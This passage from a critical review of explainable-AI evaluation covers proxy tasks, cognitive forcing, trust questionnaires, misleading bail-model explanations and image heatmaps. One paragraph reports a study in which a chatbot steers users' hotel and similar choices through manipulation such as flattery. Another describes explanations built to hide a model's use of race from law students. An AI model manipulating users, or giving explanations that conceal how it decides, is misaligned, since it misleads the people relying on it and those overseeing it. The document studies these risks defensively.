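Always giving the true answer would have scored zero on the AI's six errors. Participants scored about 40 per cent on them, so they were not just repeating the true answer, but tossing a coin would have scored 50 per cent. With Hase and Bansal's controls, which are an equal number of right and wrong outputs and a group that sees no explanations, the researchers could have measured whether either kind of explanation improved people's predictions. A better proxy task might or might not have found the same advantage for examples that the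 decision task found.

Buçinca and colleagues tested a modest hypothesis, that the results of proxy tasks "may not predict" those of realistic ones. A single counterexample is enough to support this, but it can't show how often proxy tasks mislead, because an experiment with two kinds of explanation gives only one comparison between them. To estimate how well one task predicts the other, researchers would have to test many explanation methods on both.

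### The attention account

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the different results to attention, because people judging the food can skip the explanations. Participants in the proxy task rated the ingredient explanations more mentally demanding than the example explanations (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5), and 61 per cent said the ingredients required more thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who had to do this thinking preferred the easier explanations. People in the decision task could avoid it by accepting the AI's recommendation, and they may also have assumed that an AI with more demanding explanations was more competent.

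This account fits both the reversal of preference and the greater overreliance with ingredients. But the researchers did not report how long people looked at the explanations, and they reported mental demand ratings only for the proxy task. So we don't know whether people in the decision task read the ingredients carefully and found them convincing, or hardly read them.

Buçinca and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that people could not complete the proxy task without analysing the explanations. The task encouraged people to study the explanations, but the true fat content was on the screen, and anyone who assumed that the AI was usually right could answer from that alone.

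### What happened when people thought aloud

To find out why people preferred one explanation to the other, Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people, most of them graduate students, think aloud while doing the decision task in a laboratory. The researchers expected results like those of the online decision task, but the results were closer to those of the proxy task. Of the 11 participants, 8 preferred the examples, 9 said they trusted them more, and 10 found them easier to understand.

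The researchers suspect that thinking aloud changed how people did the task. People have to read an explanation before they can comment on it, so thinking aloud may have directed their attention to the explanations, much as the proxy task did. If so, asking people to think aloud to find out whether they use explanations may change whether they use them.

Only 11 people thought aloud, but chance alone probably doesn't explain their preferences. If people thinking aloud preferred examples at the online rate of 37 per cent, 8 or more in a group of 11 would prefer them only about 2 per cent of the time. But the participants also differed from the online workers. They were students aged 23 to 29, mainly from design, biomedical engineering and education, and might have preferred the examples even if they had worked in silence. A fair test would assign people from the same group to work silently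 or think aloud.

Participants' comments were mixed. One liked the examples because similar pictures suggested that the AI "had data backing it up". Another trusted the lists because an AI that had correctly recognised steak would probably know more about its fat content than they did. Many said that examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often when it showed examples, the opposite of the online result. Some had not noticed that the main photograph showed a different food from the four beside it.

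Participants also lost less trust in the AI's later recommendations when its mistake seemed a reasonable one for an AI to make. Inconsistent mistakes damaged trust more. For example, one participant had decided that the AI recognised food by its shape and colour, and then could not see why it failed to recognise a dessert after correctly identifying others.

### Making people think before they accept advice

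If people overrely on AI because they don't pay attention, making them think should improve their decisions even when the explanations stay the same. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with cognitive forcing, which interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they reason instead of following a habit or rule of thumb. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to go through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative.

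The new task was also about food but was harder. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a replacement with few carbohydrates and a similar flavour. They picked each from a list of about ten, so someone guessing at random would get both right about 1 per cent of the time. The simulated AI was again right 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate ingredient instead. Its explanations listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, each with its reduction in carbohydrates and similarity in flavour.

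The 199 participants each tried two of several designs. Some got no help from the AI. In two designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared at once, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The other three used cognitive forcing:

- On demand: people saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- Update: people made their own decision first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
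- Wait: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The table combines the designs of each type, since the researchers found no significant differences within either type.

| | No AI | Shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
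| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Also chose it when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing lowered overreliance on the AI when it suggested the wrong ingredient, from 64 to 48 per cent (p = .003). But people in the cognitive forcing conditions still did much worse on these meals than people without an AI, who found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time.

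Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans (2026)* describes the finding as better decisions but lower usability, though decisions improved only on the meals where the AI was wrong. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people found the correct ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, and about 67 per cent with forcing. Forcing seems to have made people less likely to follow the AI's good advice as well as its bad advice, which would explain why there was no overall benefit.

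It is unclear whether people studied the explanations more carefully or ignored the AI more often. People who ignore it will catch more of its errors because they rely on their own judgement. In the on-demand design, some may never have clicked the button. In the update design, some may have kept their first answer because they had already committed to it. The experiment had no group that got cognitive forcing and recommendations but no explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed.

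Judging by the averages, people were probably somewhat selective about when to overrule the AI. If they had ignored it at random, they would have had to do so on nearly half the meals to catch as many errors as they did. Their accuracy on the meals the AI got right would then have fallen to about 57 per cent, well below the 67 per cent they seem to have achieved. Their own knowledge of food may have guided them as much as anything in the explanations.

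Buçinca and colleagues connect this result to their earlier work by treating a proxy task as a strong form of cognitive forcing. They conclude that proxy tasks are likely to give more optimistic results than decision tasks in which people see simple explanations. The experiment supports part of this argument, since the way people received an explanation affected their decisions even though its content was the same, but it did not include a proxy task. In the 2020 experiments, people were right less often in the proxy task than in the decision task with explanations. These scores are hard to compare, though, because one counts correct predictions about the AI and the other counts correct judgements about food.

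### Did people dislike the designs that helped them?

The comparison between designs only partly supports the 2021 paper's summary, which states that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 without forcing), but they did not like them significantly less or trust them significantly less (average trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without). Ratings for mental demand were almost identical.

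The claim rests mainly on correlations. Trust and preference were both correlated with lower accuracy when the AI was wrong, while people who found the task harder were better at spotting the ingredient the AI had missed. These correlations may reflect differences between people more than differences between designs. Someone who trusts AI will tend to follow its advice, and so make more mistakes when it is wrong. That would produce a negative correlation between trust and accuracy even if every design were equally good.

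Buçinca and colleagues also used a four-item questionnaire to measure participants' Need for Cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys mental effort, and split them into two groups at the median. High scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones, while low scorers rated the two about the same. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly benefited people who already enjoyed thinking, and could therefore widen the performance gap between the two groups.

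The evidence for a wider gap depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among high scorers, which was statistically significant, and from 3 to 6 per cent among low scorers, which was not. But both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient, with high scorers improving from 8 to 29 per cent and low scorers from 9 to 26 per cent. A significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ, and the researchers did not report a direct test of whether forcing helped one group more.

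### Later tests of cognitive forcing

Earlier results in medicine were mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites one study in which a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in practice cases, and another in which training in cognitive forcing did not reduce their errors. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that interrupting people while they decide works better than training them to catch their own errors.

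*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* later tried to make people think through AI advice by giving them only part of an explanation, so that they would have to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. So people do not always have to be forced to use an explanation, at least in tasks like these, where a full explanation may let them check an answer directly.

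*AI Watchdog (2026)* tested forcing with 150 people who made choices, such as which hotel to book, while a chatbot tried to steer them with manipulative tactics such as flattery. Without help, participants followed the chatbot's steering 71.7 per cent of the time. A warning during the conversation reduced this to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0 per cent, which was not significantly different from either of the other two. The experiment therefore did not show that the extra thinking helped or did harm. Unlike the food experiments, it required people to recognise manipulation rather than check an explanation of an AI's output.

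*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) on decisions about mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed to protect people from a biased AI. *Who Does What?* notes that some researchers have even found forcing makes people more likely to defer to a machine. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026) describes the results of interventions against overreliance as mixed, and argues that researchers have focused on what people do without explaining how an AI's output enters their reasoning.

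In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose one such explanation, that people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with a task. They treat cognitive forcing as a change to the costs, which suggests that making explanations easier to check could also reduce overreliance. Ease of checking could explain why full explanations succeeded in the path-finding and grammar tasks. It could also explain why people in the fat-content experiment caught more errors with photographs, if a mismatch between two pictures takes less effort to notice than a mistake in a list.

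*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! (2023)* objects that, with cognitive forcing, people still get an explanation of only the AI's answer and no help in judging the alternatives. In the carbohydrate task, when the AI overlooked the right ingredient, it listed replacements for the wrong one. Someone who waited 30 seconds and read the explanation carefully could learn that the AI had missed something, but the AI would not help them choose a replacement for the right ingredient.

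## Self-reported trust, satisfaction and understanding

When people in the nutrition experiments made their own judgments about the plates, most trusted and preferred the AI whose explanations led them to accept more of its mistakes. Researchers still often rely on ratings because a questionnaire takes a few minutes and works with any kind of explanation. But people may give higher ratings even when an explanation has misinformed them about the model.

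### What people rate

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed one questionnaire for satisfaction with an explanation and another for trust in the system. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the AI. Users rate eight statements from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"), so totals run from 8 to 40. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), which adapted both questionnaires for an app, the first statement is "From the explanation, I understand how the app works."

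The trust questionnaire includes the statements "The outputs of the app are very predictable" and "I am wary of the app". The wariness item is reverse-scored, so agreeing with it lowers the total. A participant can agree that the outputs are predictable without having to predict any of them.

To validate the satisfaction questionnaire, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers which statements were essential. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details, which many found confusing. They also reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. This statistic measures how consistently people answer a questionnaire's items, and values near 1 indicate high consistency.

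Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of how phones give directions, how cruise control works and how computers predict hurricanes. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference just short of statistical significance. The higher average exceeds the published questionnaire's maximum of 40, so the test must have used a different version or scoring method. The bad explanations contained errors, but they were also sparse and included irrelevant details. The test therefore can't show whether people would give a low rating to a false explanation that is detailed and well written.

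Consistent answers don't show that a questionnaire measures trust, either. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used the satisfaction questionnaire and a German questionnaire on trust in automation, and reported an alpha of 0.73 for the trust items and 0.68 for the distrust items. These values show that people answered similar items fairly consistently, but they could be just as high if everyone's answers depended on how much they liked the look of the screen.

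Hoffman and colleagues hypothesised that satisfying explanations help users form an accurate picture of the AI, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They recommended measuring each of these separately and did not propose satisfaction as a substitute for the other measures. A researcher who collects only satisfaction ratings has to assume that the other effects follow.

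### Trust, reliance and good reasons for trust

According to Hoffman and colleagues, a trust questionnaire should ask at least whether people trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. Trust is an attitude, so it can differ from reliance, which is behaviour. A loan officer might distrust a classifier but follow it because she has fifty applications to finish that day. If she is asked whether she would follow its advice, her answer is only a prediction of her behaviour. Researchers can observe reliance directly by counting how often people accept recommendations. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) take this approach to trust in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, looking at when and how often people follow a model's predictions and leaving out subjective ratings.

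High trust is desirable only if the model deserves it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) call a model trustworthy if it can do what the user trusts it to do, such as predicting correctly or not discriminating by race, and they call a user's trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) similarly cautions that trust depends on more than trustworthiness.

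Suppose a company gives an accurate loan classifier a polished interface. A loan officer who trusts the classifier because of the interface has unwarranted trust, even though the classifier is good, because she would trust it just as much if it became worse. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Researchers can't tell from a single rating whether an officer has noticed the classifier's accuracy or likes its interface.

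They also argue that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. On this view, many online experiments would not measure trust, because participants lose little or nothing if the model is wrong.

### The law students and the bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed that an explanation can make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom American courts had released on bail, and built a model that labelled defendants risky if it predicted they would flee or commit another crime.

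Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students, all with at least some knowledge of bail decisions, which facts a bail model should and should not use. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. One of its rules labelled African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The model consisted of readable if–then rules, so they could show some students exactly how it worked.

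They also produced three explanations, each a different set of rules that imitated the model's outputs. They adapted an existing method that searches for short rules agreeing with a model, so that they could exclude some features and favor others. The most misleading explanation did not mention race or gender. One of its rules classified a defendant charged with a felony as risky if he had missed a court date before and had at least one previous arrest.

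These rules could match the model's outputs because features in real data overlap. Lakkaraju and Bastani show this with a model that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which always have the same value. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_2 \ge 0$. An explanation stating that it outputs 1 whenever $x_1 \ge 0$ is right about every output. Researchers call this kind of agreement fidelity. The explanation has perfect fidelity, but it is unfaithful because the model never uses $x_1$.

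In the main study, each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations. They then answered a yes-or-no question about whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
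| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Most misleading explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the most misleading explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model. The ratio is very uncertain because each group had only about ten people. The figures are consistent with one student in eleven trusting the model in one group and eight in nine in the other. If one more of the eleven had trusted it, the ratio would have halved. But if those counts are right, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand.

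All the students judged the same model, so the rise in trust can't reflect any difference in trustworthiness. Only the students who read the model's own rules, rather than the misleading ones, could see that it used race and gender. The researchers did not test the students' knowledge separately, but the students' written reasons suggest that trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules. The students reacted sensibly to what they saw, but more of them trusted the model when they had worse information about what it used.

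Forward simulation might not have caught the problem, because someone who followed the misleading rules exactly would predict about 98 per cent of the model's outputs on ordinary defendants. A counterfactual test that changed only a defendant's race could expose the problem.

Letting people explore the model may also help. Another six students could use a tool that produced different explanations on request, including ones showing how the model treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one said they would trust the model.

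The experiment shows that such deception is possible, but not how often ordinary explanation methods mislead people, because Lakkaraju and Bastani designed theirs to hide what the students would object to. The question was also hypothetical, and none of the students would be held responsible for a bad bail decision, so by the standard of Jacovi, Miller and colleagues their answers were at best an imperfect measure of trust.

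### Feeling that one understands

Ratings can also be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips and bicycles, and lower their ratings after trying to explain how the devices work. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that, for the same reason, more explanatory material might make an AI system feel more trustworthy without improving people's understanding of it.

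Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* Participants played private lenders on a fictional website and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each request. SHAP scores determined the cell colours, with red for facts that raised the estimated risk and blue for facts that lowered it.

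Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part by video call with a moderator. Another 107 were crowd workers without a moderator. Both groups rated their understanding from 1 to 7 several times:

| Average rating after... | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| seeing the outputs without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
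| answering eight questions about its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the eight questions asked which of five ranges, such as 0 to 20 per cent, the model's estimate would fall into. The other two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest estimated risk. People with a moderator got 2.85 right on average and crowd workers 2.66, while guessing at random would give 1.86.

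The crowd workers' ratings rose significantly when they saw the explanations. If the study had ended there, the explanations would have seemed successful. The ratings hardly changed during the test, although the workers got about two-thirds of the answers wrong. Once the workers saw their results, the ratings fell by a full point, to below their level before the explanations were shown.

After writing an account of the model, participants with a moderator rated their understanding lower, at 3.95, which was close to their final rating. Writing the account made no significant difference to the crowd workers' ratings, but they also spent less time on it, an average of 6.7 minutes compared with 10.9 for the moderated group. Asking participants to explain a model before they rate their understanding might therefore make the ratings more realistic, but perhaps only if they make a serious attempt.

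The ratings and the test scores conflict less than they seem to. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding which facts mattered more than others. Someone could know this and still put an estimate in the wrong range. The crowd workers' answers were on average 1.2 ranges away from the correct one, compared with 1.7 for random guessing, so they had some idea of how the model behaved. The final fall in ratings may partly reflect disappointment with a low score on a hard test.

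The experiment also does not show that the explanations were useless, because nobody answered prediction questions before seeing the explanations. It shows more clearly that people adjusted their ratings of their own understanding only after somebody pointed out their mistakes.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) extends the idea to people who ask language models for advice about their lives. It argues that a fluent, orderly account of a problem can make them feel they finally understand it, and so make them less likely to check the advice elsewhere. This argument is a plausible extension of the earlier findings, not an experimental result.

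### What ratings may still be good for

One practical reason to ask people what they think of an explanation is that it can't help them if they refuse to use the system. Hoffman and colleagues point to early medical diagnosis programs, whose developers added explanations after realising that doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. They suggest that the most direct test of an explainable system may be how hard it is to get people to adopt it, but acknowledge that a shallow explanation may be enough to persuade many users.

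If ratings predict adoption, they can help a company judge whether its loan officers will abandon a new tool. But the law students' answers were also about adoption, and most of those who saw the misleading explanation said they would deploy a model that used race.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) offer evidence that ratings are also related to performance. Their 286 online participants answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary people's preferences and actions, with suggestions from a virtual agent. Seven groups each got a different kind of explanation, and one group got none. The agent was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions.

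At the end, participants rated 30 statements about the explanations from 1 to 7, and Silva and colleagues summed the ratings into a single score. Some statements were about simulatability, such as "I would be able to repeat the steps that the agent took". These measure whether people think they could simulate the agent, rather than whether they can. In this study there were no real steps to repeat, because the researchers had written the explanations themselves and decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

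People who gave the explanations higher scores also tended to trust the agent more (correlation .56) and to answer more questions correctly (.15). The correlation with accuracy was statistically significant but weak, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation between people. Participants saw the correct answer and their running total after every question, so doing well may have led them to rate the explanations more highly. Silva and colleagues say they did not investigate causes, but later write that explainability "significantly improves performance", which their correlation can't establish.

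Silva and colleagues also found no relation between the scores and how often people accepted the agent's suggestions, whether those suggestions were right or wrong. This suggests that ratings don't predict use, though the result may not apply to adoption, since participants couldn't choose to work without the agent.

### Differences between people and differences between methods

Even a strong correlation across people would not show that the highest-rated explanation method is the best one. A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose that person $i$, using method $m$, gives a rating $R$ and achieves an accuracy $P$:

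$$R_{im} = a_i + b_m, \qquad P_{im} = c_i + d_m$$

Here $a_i$ and $c_i$ depend on the person, and $b_m$ and $d_m$ depend on the method. A correlation across people who use the same method shows whether $a$ and $c$ are related, but someone choosing between methods needs to know whether $b$ and $d$ are related.

Suppose careful loan officers rate an explanation 6 and get 80 per cent of decisions right, while careless ones rate it 4 and get 60 per cent right. A designer then adds attractive charts, which raise every officer's rating by one point but change no decisions. Higher ratings still go with better decisions among officers who see the new version. The bank could use the ratings to guess which officers need more training, but it would be wrong to use them to choose between the two versions, because the new one is rated higher without improving decisions.

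In Silva and colleagues' study, average scores for the different kinds of explanation ranged from 145 for a table of the agent's probabilities to 177 for a description of what would have changed its answer. The group without explanations averaged 158. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, trust or acceptance of the agent's suggestions, but with about 36 people per group, the study could have missed small differences. Groups with higher average scores tended to report more trust. The correlation was about .55 when calculated from the published averages, but eight averages are too few to rule out chance.

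Hase and Bansal's analysis of ratings compared individual responses, while the nutrition experiments compared two kinds of explanation. To learn whether ratings identify the most helpful methods, researchers would need average ratings and average performance for many methods. Adding participants makes each average more precise, but a study of eight conditions still provides only eight pairs of averages.

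## Image heatmaps: do computed scores predict what people learn?

Many researchers rely on computed scores because studies with participants take time and money. For heatmaps over photographs, the usual score estimates faithfulness, and researchers assume that a more faithful map will teach people more about the classifier. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, using six heatmap methods and 1,150 online participants. The scores gave little indication of which maps would help people predict a classifier.

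### How to make a heatmap

Occlusion is the easiest heatmap method to picture. It covers a small patch of the photograph, runs the classifier again and records how far the score for a label such as "wolf" falls. It repeats this across the whole photograph. The places where the score fell most get the strongest colour.

The other five methods in the study use gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Saliency colours each pixel by the size of its gradient, which often gives a speckled map. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from 80 noisy copies of the photograph to remove the speckle. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, which represents the photograph as a coarse grid, so its maps show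 broad patches.

### Scoring a heatmap by deleting pixels

To find out whether a heatmap has marked the right pixels, researchers can remove them and see whether the classifier changes its output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a deletion score that works like this:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap.
2. Replace the top few with a constant colour, run the classifier and note the probability it gives to the original class.
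3. Repeat with more and more pixels until none are left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good, because it means that the probability fell quickly. Suppose a classifier is 90 per cent sure that a photograph shows a goldfish. As we remove the pixels a quarter at a time, in the order given by one heatmap, the probability falls to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The area is

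$$0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{0.90+0.30}{2} + \tfrac{0.30+0.10}{2} + \tfrac{0.10+0.05}{2} + \tfrac{0.05+0.05}{2}\right) \approx 0.23.$$

If another heatmap ranks the background first, the probability might fall to 0.85, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.05, which gives an area of 0.63. Colin and colleagues subtract the area from 1 so that a higher score means a more faithful heatmap. The first heatmap then scores 0.77 and the second 0.37.

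Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to keep people out of the evaluation. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful heatmap will highlight the road, but someone who compares the map with an outline of the car will give it a lower score. The example supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point that human opinion can't measure faithfulness, but it gives no reason to think people will learn more from maps with better computed scores.

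The score also depends on how the researcher removes pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so they replaced pixels with a constant colour instead of blurring them. But a photograph with a grey hole is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the probability may fall for that reason alone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that results are sensitive to the size of the removed pieces and to which class's probability the researcher tracks. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) points out that the score uses only the ranking of the pixels. A map with one bright spot and a map with a broad glow can therefore get the same score if they rank the pixels identically, though they look quite different to a person.

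Other faithfulness scores can give the opposite result. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compared three criteria, including two for explanations that highlight words. Sufficiency checks whether the highlighted words alone keep the output's probability high, while comprehensiveness checks whether deleting them lowers it. For example, a review might contain both "dreadful" and "boring", either of which is enough for a classifier to output "negative". An explanation that highlights only "dreadful" scores well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "boring" remains after "dreadful" is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of their three criteria can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify what it claims about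 the model, so whoever picks a score has to justify it for the intended use, such as telling a loan applicant the main reasons for a rejection.

### Learning to predict the classifier

Participants in Colin and colleagues' study completed three sessions. In each session, they studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new ones. Six groups studied the photographs with heatmaps, each group using a different heatmap method, and a seventh saw no heatmaps. An eighth saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the classifier, to control for the possibility that any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention.

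The test photographs never had heatmaps, so there was no label leakage. Participants could look back at the five photographs they had just studied, which should have reduced the forgetting that affected some of Hase and Bansal's participants. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so the effect of practice could not be mistaken for an effect of the heatmaps. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a practice session, a quiz or an attention check. They analysed the answers of 723 people, about 30 per group in each of three scenarios.

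For each method, they calculated a utility score:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\left(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\right)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output on a new photograph $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ photographs with heatmaps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same photographs without heatmaps. In the first scenario, people with Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent of outputs correctly in the three sessions, compared with 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent for people without heatmaps. The ratios of these accuracies are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and Grad-CAM's overall utility is 1.34.

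Because utility is a ratio, the same number can mean different things in different scenarios. People without heatmaps averaged 62 per cent in the first scenario and 75 per cent in the second. Even perfect predictions in the second would give a utility of 1.33, slightly below Grad-CAM's utility in the first.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The table shows average accuracy over the three sessions, with utility in brackets. Results in bold were significantly better than those without a heatmap.

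| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Saliency | 65.6% (1.06) | **84.8% (1.13)** | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | **83.4% (1.11)** | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0% (1.20)** | **85.0% (1.13)** | 55.6% (0.93) |
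| Occlusion | **74.9% (1.22)** | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5% (1.34)** | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |

The first scenario tested whether heatmaps can reveal a bias. The researchers had trained a classifier on photographs of huskies and wolves so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Like Hase and Bansal, they balanced correct and incorrect outputs. Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly. Saliency and Gradient × Input made little difference, and the 10-point gain with Integrated Gradients was not statistically significant.

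In the second scenario, a classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. It seemed to rely on the veins or the edges, and the researchers tested whether people who knew no botany could learn this strategy from heatmaps. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly. The researchers did not balance correct and incorrect outputs, because they expected participants to know nothing about the plants. Participants may therefore have predicted the classifier's outputs by learning to recognise the two families, with the heatmaps showing them where to look.

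Saliency was the least useful method for huskies but one of the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its fine dots suit thin veins but break up a large area like snow into confusing speckle. Grad-CAM's broad patches would suit large areas but be too coarse for thin veins.

The third scenario used the mistakes of a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and the researchers again showed equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. No method helped. With about 30 people in a group, the study could have missed a gain of a few points, but probably not one as large as Grad-CAM's with huskies. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) had similarly found, in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, that heatmaps helped participants notice some features a network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output on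 new images.

### Did the faithfulness scores pick the useful maps?

Colin and colleagues compared each method's utility with its deletion score and found at most a weak relation, possibly a negative one. The methods that helped least with huskies and leaves were among the best by deletion score. The scores also didn't explain why heatmaps failed with foxes. Two other faithfulness scores did no better.

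The comparison gives reason not to choose a method by its deletion score, but it can't show that faithfulness is irrelevant. With only six methods in each scenario, a correlation has to exceed about .81 to be statistically significant. The methods also differ in how speckled or coarse their maps look, which could hide a benefit of faithfulness. Other researchers have compared computed scores with fraud analysts' ratings instead.

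The researchers also considered whether some maps are too complicated for people to use. They measured complexity by how much a standard image format could compress each map. Simpler maps were more useful with huskies, but the results for leaves were inconclusive, and the fox maps were no more complicated than the others.

They preferred a different explanation for the failure with foxes: a heatmap shows which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If the map highlights a fox's ears, a person still doesn't know whether their width, colour or pointedness matters. This should be a bigger problem when the highlighted parts look alike in both classes. The researchers measured that likeness with a program designed to approximate human judgements of similarity. The scores were 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes and 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves. Across all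 18 combinations of method and scenario, the correlation between similarity and utility is about −.75, calculated from the published figures.

Much of this correlation comes from the difference between foxes and the other two scenarios, which also used different classifiers and photographs. In the leaves scenario, Integrated Gradients helped people significantly even though its similarity was 0.41, as high as any value for foxes. So the failure can't be due simply to similarity above some threshold, which Colin and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation.

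*CRAFT* (2022) describes a method that supplies the missing information about "what". It finds visual patterns that recur across many photographs, then shows people cropped examples of each pattern and where it occurs in a given photograph. In the same three scenarios, people who saw its explanations predicted about 94 per cent of the husky classifier's outputs, for a utility of 1.53. Utility was 1.15 for leaves but 0.87 for foxes, lower than for any of the heatmaps. Missing information about "what" may therefore not be the whole problem with foxes. The cropped examples may have shown the wrong details, or the classifier's mistakes may follow no rule that people can pick up from 15 photographs.

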